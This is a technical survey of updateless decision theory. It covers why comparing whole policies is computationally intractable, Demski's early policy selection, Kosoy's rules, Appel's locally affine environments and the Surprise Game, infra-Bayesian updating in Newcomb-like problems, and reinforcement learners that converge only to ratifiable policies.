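Dai's game and the coin game each have only four policies, but most problems have far more than any computer could compare. To rank the policies, the agent also has to know in advance what each one would lead to.

### Counting the policies

An agent with *m* possible outputs and *k* possible inputs has *m*ᵏ policies, since it can pair any output with each input. The umbrella problem has 2² = 4 policies. An input of ten bits has 1,024 possible values, so an agent with two outputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, or about 10³⁰⁸, whereas a rule that considers only the input received compares just the two outputs.

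One of these policies takes only 128 bytes to store, because it consists of 1,024 yes-or-no answers. Searching for the best one is harder, because each extra bit of input doubles the number of entries in the table and squares the number of possible tables.

The agent doesn't always have to search through every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. When the effects of its outputs add up, as in counterfactual mugging, it can choose each output separately, so 1,024 inputs with two possible outputs each require only 2,048 evaluations. The number of mappings matters when outputs interact, but a rule that chooses only one output then also has to estimate its responses to the other 1,023 inputs.

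Alexander Appel, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor and tried to turn UDT into a usable algorithm, counted the policies of an agent that acts repeatedly. Between actions, the agent receives an observation. Its policy has to name an action for every sequence of observations it might have seen so far, including the empty sequence at the start. With two possible observations and *n* steps, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sequences. If there are also two actions, the numbers are:

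| Steps | Sequences that need an action | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | a number with over 315,000 digits |

This growth is double-exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### A world that rewards one policy

A cleverer search can't avoid this in general. Appel pointed out that for any policy, one can describe an environment that gives the agent a good outcome if it has exactly that policy and a terrible outcome otherwise. When a policy fails there, the agent learns only that this policy was wrong. If each of *N* policies is equally likely to be the right one, trying them one at a time, in any order, takes (*N* + 1)/2 attempts on average.

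As in the coin game, an agent with two wrong outputs gains nothing by correcting only one. An agent that chooses an output only for the input it received will therefore expect its options to lead to different results only if it thinks all its other outputs might already be right.

If the agent's prior specifies the winning policy, the agent can adopt it. Appel was concerned with algorithms that must do well in every environment of this general type. He thought research on UDT had stalled because nobody had narrowed the type down. One restriction he later studied is that the effects of small changes to a policy roughly add up.

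### Teams that cannot communicate

The best policy can be hard to find even when the whole problem fits in a table of modest size. Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Such an algorithm for even one would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

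In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered two agents that observe different things and have to make compatible decisions without communicating. If each agent has two options, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether they have policies that always succeed. Fixing one agent's response to one observation may rule out one of the other agent's options, leaving it only one. The algorithm follows these consequences until it finishes or finds a contradiction. If one agent has three options, the problem is NP-hard.

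Often no pair of policies always succeeds, so the team has to decide which failures to accept. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (1985) that minimising the expected cost is then NP-hard, even for two members with two options each, and even if every cost is 0 or 1.

The team members can represent versions of one agent that receive different inputs. So if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as complexity theorists believe, no whole-policy agent can find the best policy quickly in every problem of this kind.

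An algorithm that is slow in the worst case may still find the best policy quickly in most problems. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged that average performance may matter more in practice, and one of their examples shows how much a problem's structure can help. Two sensors each take a measurement and send one bit to a centre, which combines the bits to choose between two hypotheses. If a measurement has 1,024 possible values, a sensor has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for when to send a 1. But if the measurements are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor does best to send a 1 when its measurement favours one hypothesis by more than some threshold. That leaves 1,025 candidate rules for each sensor, or about a million pairs, which a computer can check one by one. Without the independence assumption, the problem is NP-hard.

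Tsitsiklis and Athans traced the difficulty to problems without the concave payoffs that Radner's condition requires. In these problems, a policy that no member can improve alone is relatively easy to find, but no simple test shows whether it is the best. They suggested letting team members exchange messages even when they could manage without them, because this might save a lot of computing. Two copies of an agent in the same world could do that, but an agent that has seen heads can't exchange messages with the version of itself that would have seen tails.

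### Games with a forgetful player

Game theorists have studied much the same difficulty as a problem of memory. They draw a game as a tree in which each branching point is either a chance event or a decision. An information set is a group of decisions that the player cannot tell apart. A player with perfect recall remembers all its earlier moves and every information set it has passed through.

Dai's game becomes a game for one forgetful player if copy 1 chooses first and copy 2 then chooses without knowing what copy 1 did. If a predictor simulates the agent, the simulated decision belongs to the same information set as the real one. Each information set is then an input, and UDT1.1 picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, as calculated at the start of the game.

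Koller and Megiddo's *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1992) studies games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It proves that determining whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. For players with perfect recall, it gives an algorithm that finds the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

The problem is still hard without an opponent. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, asked whether a lone player has a strategy with an expected utility of at least *t*. Deciding this is NP-hard even if no path through the tree has more than four moves, each information set offers two actions, and the player never enters the same information set twice. If each information set offers three actions, it is NP-hard even if no path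 has more than three moves.

Even an agent that considers one input, or information set, can face an intractable problem if it can randomise and may pass through that information set more than once, like the absent-minded driver. It must then find the best probability for each action. Accepting a slightly worse strategy doesn't reliably help, because unless another widely held conjecture is false, no algorithm can guarantee a strategy within any chosen margin of the best in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the inverse of the margin.

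An agent could settle for a strategy that it sees no reason to abandon, like the updating causal agent in Taylor's theorem. Tewolde and colleagues showed that for a broad class of games, finding such a strategy approximately is probably not NP-hard, though nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. But the strategy may be poor. In one of their games, the best strategy is worth 1.25, but the causal agent may settle for one worth 0 and Oesterheld's evidential agent for one worth 1.

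*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, extended this work to games with several players. It compared how hard it is to find two kinds of strategies: those that no player would want to replace as a whole, and those in which no player, reasoning either causally or evidentially, would want to change any single decision.

### When a short description needs a huge policy

These results on forgetful players measure a problem's size by its game tree, which lists every possible course of events. Ten rounds with two possible actions and two possible observations in each give a tree with about a million endings. People usually describe such a problem more compactly, by listing the states the world can be in and the probabilities of moving between them.

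Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) used descriptions of this kind in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. In their problems, two or more agents act repeatedly towards a common goal, and each knows only its own observations. If there are fewer steps than states, determining whether the team can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

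The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a board of, say, 1,024 squares on each side and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents each receive the position of a randomly chosen square, bit by bit, and then name a tile for it. The reward depends on whether their answers could belong to the same correctly tiled board, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their policies agree on a tile for every square. Each position takes 20 bits to state, but the policies have to cover more than a million squares.

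The corresponding problem for a single agent that remembers all its observations is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with polynomial memory, though possibly not in polynomial time. That agent can update as it goes, because the world responds only to what it actually does. Bernstein and colleagues' result applies to a whole-policy agent when its decisions in different places have to fit together and it can't combine its observations from those places.

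A single-output rule saves work by allowing policies that may not be the best. None of these results shows that it can find the best policy with less work.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The other main drawback, which a faster computer would not remove, is that a whole-policy agent chooses its policy using its prior, when it knows least about the world. This did no harm in Dai's urn problem because the prior covered every order in which the balls could come out.

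Suppose instead that the umbrella agent sees an orange sky, to which its prior gave probability zero. Its policy can contain an entry for "orange", but that entry doesn't affect the policy's expected utility, so the rule ranks both outputs equally. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't help either, because the agent would have to divide by zero. A person might suspect smoke from a fire and stay indoors, but an agent that must keep to its original policy can't use a new idea like that.

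In the online discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, one contributor accepted that it helps to have a prior that allows for surprises. But every prior has limits, and the contributor argued that an agent reaches them long before it knows enough to commit itself to anything forever. Other agents make this worse because they make the world much more complicated.

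Appel counted how much the prior has to contain. If the world can respond to the agent's whole policy, a complete description of it must give the probabilities of the next observation for every combination of a policy and a sequence of past observations. With five steps, two actions and two observations, that takes about 67 billion numbers. UDT1.1 needs this information before it starts, while an updating agent would gather information about the world as it went along. Appel complained that nobody had explained where UDT1.1's information came from.

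### Plannable and unplanned observations

A policy lists responses to inputs such as "cloudy", but the agent also responds to the results of its own calculations. Appel called an observation plannable if the agent can write an entry for it in its policy ahead of time. An observation is unplanned if the agent can't write that entry ahead of time or didn't do so.

In the umbrella problem, the colour of the sky is plannable. The agent also calculates that policy 2 has an expected utility of 7.5, and it would choose differently if that number were lower. In that sense it observes the number and reacts to it, but the policy has no entry for that observation. Appel's own examples include the estimated value of making a sandwich when one is in the kitchen but not hungry, and the effect of one's wartime decisions on the chance that war breaks out.

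Adding entries for these numbers too, such as "if I calculate that this action is worth 0.03, do that", would never make the table cover everything the agent reacts to. To choose good entries, the agent would have to calculate how well each one works, and the results would be new observations it hadn't planned for. Adding entries for those would require more calculations, so the table would grow at every round.

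Ignoring unplanned observations would be costly, because an agent generally does better if it can fit its action to what it learns:

max over *y* of E[*f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ E[max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* is what the agent learns, *y* is its action and *f* is its utility, and the action does not affect *x*. In the umbrella problem, the best fixed action is to take the umbrella, which is worth 7.0, while choosing after seeing the sky is worth 7.5. A policy that specifies an action for each sky is also worth 7.5. No such policy covers observations the agent didn't plan for, so the agent can benefit from those only by choosing an action after they arrive.

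Appel therefore set a more modest standard. An agent may react to its calculations as they come in, but it shouldn't do worse than if it had committed in advance to a plan that uses only plannable observations.

### Facts the agent has not calculated yet

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin falls on the boundary between these two kinds of observation, because an agent may learn the digit from the mathematics it needs to evaluate its policies.

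The forum post *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether the problem makes sense for an agent that can calculate the digit. Suppose the digit is 1, and the predictor pays on a 1 if the agent would have handed over money on a 0. An agent that has calculated the digit can adopt the policy of paying only when the predictor's claim contradicts its calculation, which costs it nothing in reality.

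The predictor has to simulate the agent with altered arithmetic to find out what it would do if the digit were 0. If the agent calculates the digit by an obscure method that the predictor fails to alter, the simulated agent still gets 1, notices the contradiction and pays. An agent that uses an ordinary method gets 0 in the simulation and refuses. The real agents have the same policy, but only the one with the obscure method receives the money. The post concludes that the problem is unfair. It also falls outside the decision-determined problems on which Kosoy wanted a theory to succeed, because the payoff depends on how the agent calculates.

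*Doubts about Updatelessness* also contains an argument for learning as much as possible before choosing a policy. A bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a predictor pays $2 if it is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if it had been 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. With the probabilities written out, the expected values are:

Always pay: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

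Pay only if the second bit is 1: 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

So the agent gains by looking at the second bit before choosing its policy for the first, but only if the predictor keeps the second bit at its actual value when it works out what the agent would have done. If the predictor changes both bits, an agent that has looked may refuse in the imagined case and lose the reward. The agent therefore needs to know what the predictor holds fixed, so that it can update on that and choose a policy for the rest.

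### Choosing a policy after a little thought

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposed an agent that thinks for a short time, chooses a policy, and then thinks for longer. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which programs bet on the statements. The prices serve as the probabilities, and they become more reliable the longer the algorithm runs.

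The agent first runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. If *f*(*n*) is log *n*, for example, an agent with a million steps available chooses its policy after about 14. Each candidate policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent picks the program with the highest expected utility according to its early beliefs, runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, and gives the program the resulting beliefs. Kosoy's rule (4′) also reserves part of the available time for choosing a program, but in Demski's version the program responds to the later calculations.

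The agent occasionally tries a random policy so that it can estimate from experience what each policy achieves. This is enough to fix the program that takes $5 when it could have had $10. The list of candidate policies has to grow slowly, because when many policies are poorly understood, the one that looks best is likely to be one the agent has overestimated.

If the agent can't calculate the digit of pi within *f*(*n*) steps, it chooses a policy of paying in that version of counterfactual mugging and sticks to it after learning the digit. The proposal also handles a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has done, and is then tempted to take both boxes. The predictor can still foresee this tendency, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that chooses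 its policy early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning does better by choosing to take only the closed box.

Demski called the method a dirty trick, because everything depends on *f* and the proposal gives no way to choose it. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are nearly chaotic. If it chooses too late, it already knows the digit and refuses to pay. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski replied that a new inductor's beliefs are too poor to recognise them.

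Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, in which even earlier beliefs determine how to use the early ones. Martín Soto, who had worked on a version of this, answered that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but also give more influence to the least informed beliefs. He argued that there is no general solution, because an agent that knew exactly which facts to ignore would either have thought about them already or have been lucky in its prior.

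The Troll Bridge puzzle raises a different objection. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses while trying a random policy, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose that by the time it chooses a policy, the agent has a proof that crossing yields 0. It would then never cross deliberately, so if it did cross, it would be trying a random policy and would get 0. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. From then on it stays put and gets 5. Making *f* grow more slowly only delays this.

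Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano asked what would happen if a program holding 90% of the inductor's betting money bet that crossing was safe. Demski thought the program would lose its money as soon as the inductor found the proof, at least if the inductor immediately becomes certain of whatever it proves, but he agreed that this needed checking.

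The agent also cannot change its policy once it has chosen one. That policy may be a program that keeps looking for better policies and does what they would do, but Demski had no guarantee that the agent's early beliefs would favour such a program. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to rewrite itself.

*Predictable Exploration*, an earlier forum post on the same idea, points out that an agent might gain a lot by planning for just a few key beliefs. Three yes-or-no beliefs give eight cases to plan for, so with two outputs there are only 256 policies. The agent would still have to decide which three beliefs to plan for.

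## Can an agent choose one output and still allow for the other inputs?

Comparing whole policies quickly becomes impossible, but an agent that chooses one output at a time has to guess what it would do on its other inputs. Several researchers have tried to keep the agent choosing a single output and either improve its guess or find the problems in which a rough guess is good enough.

### Kosoy's sixth rule

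Kosoy's rule (5) supposes that the precursor wrote a program that starts by returning a certain output on the input received. It leaves the rest of the program open. Her last rule in *Identity and quining in UDT* fills in the rest with the agent's own program. On a cloudy morning, the agent would consider this:

```python
def successor(sky):
    if sky == "cloudy":
        return "take"
    return A(sky)  # the agent's own program
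```

If G(*i*, *o*, A) is the agent's program A with such a line in front, the rule is:

(6) A(*i*) = argmax over *o* of E[U() | P() = G(*i*, *o*, A)]

On every other input, the imagined program does what the agent itself would do, so the agent no longer has to guess what its precursor might have written below the first line. It still compares only as many cases as it has outputs. A appears on both sides again, so the agent needs quining. Agents that can't read their own code have to use rules (3), (4′) or (5) instead.

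In counterfactual mugging, an agent following rule (6) pays for the same reason as an agent following rule (5). The two rules can differ only when the best response to one input depends on the response to another.

Kosoy argued that rule (6) would handle those problems too. Her argument starts from acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate or affect each other still cooperate, because each can work out how the other reasons. People who work on UDT often claim that agents in different universes could reach a Pareto optimal outcome this way, one that no agent could improve on without making another worse off. The versions of an agent that receive different inputs are like agents in different universes, except that they all want the same thing, so Kosoy thought that if acausal trade works at all, it should be easy for them. She noticed that the same argument implies that ordinary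 UDT doesn't need whole policies either.

Soares was very sceptical. Nobody had shown formally that UDT agents end up making good trades, and he saw no reason to think that an agent following rule (6) would trade even with itself. He objected, as he had to rule (5), that UDT can trade with its counterfactual versions only because it chooses a strategy without regard to its input.

Kosoy replied by asking how two cases differ. In the first, two UDT agents with the same utility function are in different universes, and each makes one decision and receives no input. If they know about each other, we would hope that they make the best pair of decisions, even though each varies only its own. In the second, a single agent exists in both universes and receives one bit telling it which universe it is in.

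Dai's coordination game is a good test because the two copies share a goal and the input tells each of them only which copy it is. Copy 1 considers the program "return A on 1, and otherwise do what I would do". If it thinks it would probably return B on 2, it chooses A, just as under UDT1. Copy 2 reasons the same way about copy 1 and also chooses A, so they get nothing. Copy 1 can't find out what it would return on 2 by running its own program on that input, because that program would try to run itself on 1.

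Kosoy's two agents without inputs do no better. If they run the same program, they choose the same letter. If they run different programs, they may happen to choose different letters, but their shared goal doesn't determine who should take A. So the two situations are alike, as her question was meant to show, but this counts against her argument. Sharing a goal removes any conflict over who gains from a trade, but the agents still have to settle on the same plan.

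The game with $10 and $20 shows this even more clearly. Two agents that each expect the other to choose $10 are right to choose $10.

The imagined line may even remove a useful correlation between the agent's answers on heads and tails. It returns "$20" on heads without any reasoning, so the agent can't infer from it whether its reasoning would lead to "$20" on tails. Kosoy wanted that independence in the anti-Newcomb problem, where the correlation did harm, but in the coin game the agent needs its two answers to be correlated.

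Soares's explanation isn't quite right either, since UDT1 pays in counterfactual mugging while varying only one output. But he was still right to ask for a proof. Benja Fallenstein, his co-author on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, pointed out that Kosoy's rules condition on statements, and that she hadn't defined exactly what this means. One can argue about what such agents would do, but not prove it. Kosoy agreed that fully specified models would be better, and she described the cooperation of her two agents as something to hope for.

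### Problems in which effects add up

In *UDT1.01*, part of a series of posts on making UDT practical, Appel (writing as Diffractor, 2024) asked which problems suit an agent that chooses one output at a time. He borrowed his approach from learning theory, where the aim is an algorithm that learns to do well in every environment of some class. No algorithm can do this if the class is too broad, but if the class is narrow enough, an algorithm that succeeds throughout it also succeeds under any prior that spreads its probability over the class.

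In Appel's model, a policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history of observations. The environment gives the probability of the next observation, which may depend on the whole policy. He calls an environment locally affine if this dependence is always a constant plus a weighted sum. With two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1, that means:

P(next observation is 1 | history *h*, policy) = *c*(*h*) + sum over *k* of *m*(*h*, *k*) × *p*(*k*)

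Here *p*(*k*) is the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history *k*, and *m*(*h*, *k*) is the influence of that choice on what the agent observes after *h*. If *m*(*h*, *k*) is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 after *k* raises the probability of observing a 1 after *h* by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere. If it is negative, the switch makes observing a 1 less likely. Appel calls the absolute values of these numbers the influence measure of *h*.

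Parfit's hitchhiker fits this form. If the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time and the agent would pay in the city with probability *p*, the agent reaches the city with probability 0.01 + 0.98*p*. Its choice in the city therefore has an influence of 0.98 on whether it gets there, which is settled earlier. In counterfactual mugging, paying on tails has an influence of 1 on whether the agent receives $10,000 on heads.

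A locally affine environment takes far less information to describe. For each history, the agent needs one constant and one influence from every history at which it acts, instead of a separate probability for every policy.

| Steps | Numbers needed for any environment | Numbers needed if it is locally affine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 67 billion | 992 |
| 10 | about 10³¹¹ | 1,047,552 |

Appel's rough formula gives about four million numbers for 10 steps, which a laptop could store. But the requirement grows exponentially, and 20 steps would take about a trillion.

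Appel later found a way to reduce the number of estimates further. An agent may have good reason to think that keeping secrets is useful in general without knowing in which situations it helps. It then needs to estimate only how each response affects its expected utility, not how the response affects each observation. For ten steps, that takes roughly 2,000 numbers. Appel wanted to reduce this again by treating similar situations as one, but he knew no principled way to group them.

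### Outgrowing early beliefs

Influence measures also help with the worry that an updateless agent commits itself when it knows least. An agent's choice in a situation has ordinary consequences, which matter in proportion to how likely the situation is. The choice may also influence how things began, because something predicted it. Appel compares this influence with the probability of the situation. If the influence is larger, the agent will tend to choose based on the choice's effect on how things began.

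This is only a rule of thumb, because it doesn't account for the stakes. A hitchhiker who plans to pay reaches the city with probability 0.99, slightly more than the influence of 0.98, but being left in the desert is still far worse than paying $1,000.

This comparison of influence with probability allows a precise requirement, which is that the average ratio of influence to probability should fall towards zero along any long history. The agent then spends less and less of its time following plans it made when it knew less. Without some such condition, an agent could spend its whole life following one exact policy because it imagined a world that rewards that policy and punishes everything else. No observation would change this, since the agent could always suppose that it was in the wrong branch and that deviating would spoil the outcome in the right one.

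Appel found that strong local affineness rules out such tyranny. This condition requires the formula above to give a probability between 0 and 1 for every policy. Suppose the agent switches each of its actions in whichever direction makes a certain observation more likely. The observation's probability then rises by the sum of all the influences on it. Since a probability can't rise by more than 1, the influences can't add up to more than 1, so no single event can depend heavily on every one of the agent's actions. The agent may still keep deferring to its earlier self along histories that it considered very improbable.

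The weaker version allows numbers below 0 or above 1. This makes it more flexible, because a locally affine environment can approximate a smooth one near any given policy, much as a tangent approximates a curve. But the guarantee about influences no longer holds.

### The Surprise Game

Local affineness is not quite enough to make UDT1 find the best policy. It means that probabilities depend on the agent's choices in a simple way, but expected utility may still depend on them in a more complicated way.

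In Appel's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. If the monster is unprepared, the agent wins 1. If the monster is prepared, the agent gets 0. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability *p* that the agent fights, so:

EU(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (1 − *p*) × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

Never fighting is worth 0.5 and always fighting is worth 0. The best plan is to fight a quarter of the time, which is worth 9/16, or about 0.56. The probability of a fight is linear in *p*, and so is the probability that the monster is prepared. The agent loses only if both happen, which produces the *p*² term.

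With only one decision, an agent can easily search all the values of *p*. Larger problems produce long polynomials that multiply responses together, and finding their maximum again requires searching over policies. Appel therefore settled for gradient ascent, which starts from some policy and repeatedly makes the small change that improves it most.

Appel thought a very crude version might do. The agent has beliefs about its own policy. It asks whether doing slightly more of some action here would raise its expected utility, then takes the action that looks best by this test. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability of fighting. An agent that expects to fight with probability 0.2 finds a slope of 0.1 and fights. An agent that expects 0.3 finds a slope of −0.1 and plays safe. If the agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, Appel expected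 them to hover around a quarter, because a steady belief above or below that would lead the agent to act in a way that proved the belief wrong. The agent would then fight about a quarter of the time without randomizing its choice.

The same rule can settle on a bad policy when responses to different inputs interact. In the coin game, let *x* be the probability of choosing $20 on heads and *y* the probability of choosing $20 on tails:

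EU(*x*, *y*) = 20*xy* + 10(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

On heads, the slope is 30*y* − 10, so the agent chooses $20 only if it expects to do so on tails with probability above 1/3. UDT1 has the same threshold, and an agent that starts below it gets stuck at $10 under either rule. In Dai's game, the rule does better once the agent's expectations differ between the copies. If the agent thinks that copy 1 probably chooses A and copy 2 probably chooses B, each copy's slope favors the choice the agent already expects from that copy.

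Appel accepted that his method would find only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. He hoped that bad local optima would be rare, because policies have many parts that can change and because gradient methods train neural networks well despite the same theoretical weakness. That hope is reasonable for large, irregular problems, but it may fail if someone has designed the problem around the agent, as may be the case when the problem includes a powerful predictor.

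The agent also has to decide whose beliefs to use, since its earlier and later selves may disagree about what an action affects. Appel has it judge effects on the future by its present beliefs, and effects on its past by the beliefs it held at the time of the event affected. It judges effects on another branch by the last beliefs it had before learning which branch it was in. An agent that has seen tails in counterfactual mugging would therefore use its beliefs from just before the toss, when heads still had a probability of one half. Appel added a correction for cases in which the earlier self had reason to expect the later one to misjudge things, for example because an opponent can see early commitments but can't follow later reasoning. The agent weighs these considerations together, so an emergency can outweigh a small promise.

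Appel planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth, but the series page lists only the first five. He wrote at the start of *UDT1.01* that he had the outline of an algorithm but hadn't fully succeeded in building one. Readers can assess the definitions and counting arguments without the algorithm, but the series contains no finished UDT1.01 to test.

### Planning for the worst case

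Kosoy and Appel had already worked together on infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing in 2020. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as an answer to two problems. The agent may be unable to consider the true environment, and the environment may simulate the agent and reward or punish it now for what it will do later.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior, without weighting some as more likely than others, and choose the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest. The idea of using such a set predates infra-Bayesianism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces it to Isaac Levi, who called the set a credal set, and to Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability.

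The set can represent a predictor even if each member is an ordinary world that responds only to what the agent actually does, because the agent's whole policy can determine which member is the worst.

In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the agent considers, for every policy, a world in which the predictor expects that policy. If the agent does something else, the description of that world contradicts itself, and the model discards that part of the probability. Discarded probability counts as no loss, so a world in which the predictor is wrong tends to look harmless, and the agent plans for the world in which the predictor is right.

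In counterfactual mugging, for example, we can measure each result as a loss between 0 and 1. Receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0, receiving nothing is a loss of about 0.99, and paying $100 is a loss of 1. In each sum below, the first term is for tails and the second is for heads.

| Policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
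| Refuse | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two terms written as a bare 0 are the contradictions. Paying has the smaller worst-case loss, so the agent plans to pay.

When the coin comes up tails, an ordinary update would delete the heads terms and double the others. The worst case would then be 1 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, and the agent would change its mind. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping a record of what it rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set by a probability distribution, a scale λ and an offset *b*. Its value is λ × (expected utility) + *b*. After an observation, these change as follows:

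new λ = λ × P(observation)

new *b* = *b* + λ × P(no such observation) × E[utility | no such observation]

The agent then rescales everything, which doesn't affect its ranking of policies. Losses work the same way as utilities. On tails, the agent stores the two heads terms from the table as offsets, 0 for the world in which the predictor expects payment and 0.495 for the other. It adds them to what it calculates for tails, gets the same worst cases as before, and pays. Appel and Kosoy call this kind of update dynamically consistent, because the earlier agent never disagrees with the later one.

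But to calculate the offset, the agent has to know how well it would have done on the inputs it didn't receive. In counterfactual mugging this is easy, because the agent makes no decision on heads. In the coin game, the value of the tails branch depends on whether the agent would choose $10 or $20 there. An agent that has already settled on $10 for tails will store the offset for $10 and find that $10 is best on heads too. The update preserves a plan, whether good or bad, so the agent has to find the plan some other way.

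Appel noted that the agent needs to know less than it seems. It doesn't need to know what it will do from now on. Even for the branches it has ruled out, it needs only the probability of reaching its current situation and the utility it would expect if it hadn't reached it. This led him to track effects on expected utility in UDT1.01.

### Which predictors can the agent learn about?

Infra-Bayesian agents one-box in Newcomb's problem, refuse to pay in XOR blackmail and pay in counterfactual mugging. Neither plain causal nor plain evidential decision theory gets all three right. Infra-Bayesian agents can also handle a transparent version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor empties the second box if it expects the agent to take both boxes *on seeing that the second is empty*.

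If the predictor is perfect, they fail in the more familiar transparent version, where the prediction is about what the agent does on seeing both boxes full. In the world where the predictor expects the agent to take both, the second box is empty, so the agent never sees two full boxes and cannot contradict the prediction. That world is therefore a possible worst case for every policy. The most the agent can guarantee itself is $1,000, and it has no reason to prefer one response to full boxes over the other.

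*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, there must be a best policy such that an agent following any worse policy sometimes does something the best policy would not do. In the transparent problem, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing them full never sees them full, so its actions never show this difference from the best policy.

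By this definition, Parfit's hitchhiker fails the test if the driver is infallible, because a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city. Counterfactual blackmail passes, because an agent that would pay the researcher sees the virus released and pays, whereas the best policy would never pay. So the trouble comes from good inputs that a bad policy prevents, not from every input that never arrives.

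Adding a little noise removes the difficulty. Suppose the predictor sometimes fills the second box even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that leaves the $1,000 whenever it sees two full boxes will then sometimes contradict the pessimistic world. Over many rounds, the probability left in that world shrinks towards zero, and the agent's results approach the best possible. More generally, the post states a theorem that when pseudocausality holds, the best results in the infra-Bayesian model converge to the best results in the actual problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

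All of this concerns what an ideal agent would do. The model behind it is enormous, because each state contains a complete policy and the observations so far. Infra-Bayesian theory allows for the other inputs by including every possible response to them in its description of the world, so on its own it doesn't reduce the computation required.

Later work has looked at how quickly such agents can learn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, studied regret, the amount by which a learner falls short of some standard, for learners whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* examines the computing required in a simpler setting, where the learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. The standard there is the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier to reach than the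 best result available in hindsight, but the learner has to discover which set of distributions it faces.

### Learners that value one action at a time

Most reinforcement learning programs estimate how good each action is in each state and choose accordingly, without reasoning about policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to such a program when the world responds to its policy.

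One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Suppose the developers let it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and find that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little travel time. During the trial, other drivers couldn't tell which kind of day it was. Once careful cars are common and everyone knows it, people may start to cut them off, and the trial's results would no longer apply.

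Bell and colleagues extended the standard model of reinforcement learning so that rewards and transitions could depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as its action. Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, one-boxing earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. Two-boxing earns 5 more for any given *p*, so the learner comes to two-box every time and earns 5, whereas always one-boxing would have earned 10.

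Whether the learner goes wrong depends on what the predictor looks at. If the predictor foresees the particular action with a fixed accuracy, one-boxing is followed by more money, and the learner can find that out by trial and error. The learner goes wrong when the prediction depends on its general tendencies, because occasionally trying one-boxing barely changes them.

Bell and colleagues proved that any policy a learner of this kind settles on must be ratifiable. Philosophers use the term for a decision that still looks best once one has made it. Here it means that every action the policy takes has the highest value *given that policy*. The proof applies to learners that explore enough, estimate values accurately in the long run and increasingly choose the action that looks best. One-boxing isn't ratifiable in their version of Newcomb's problem, so no such learner can settle on it.

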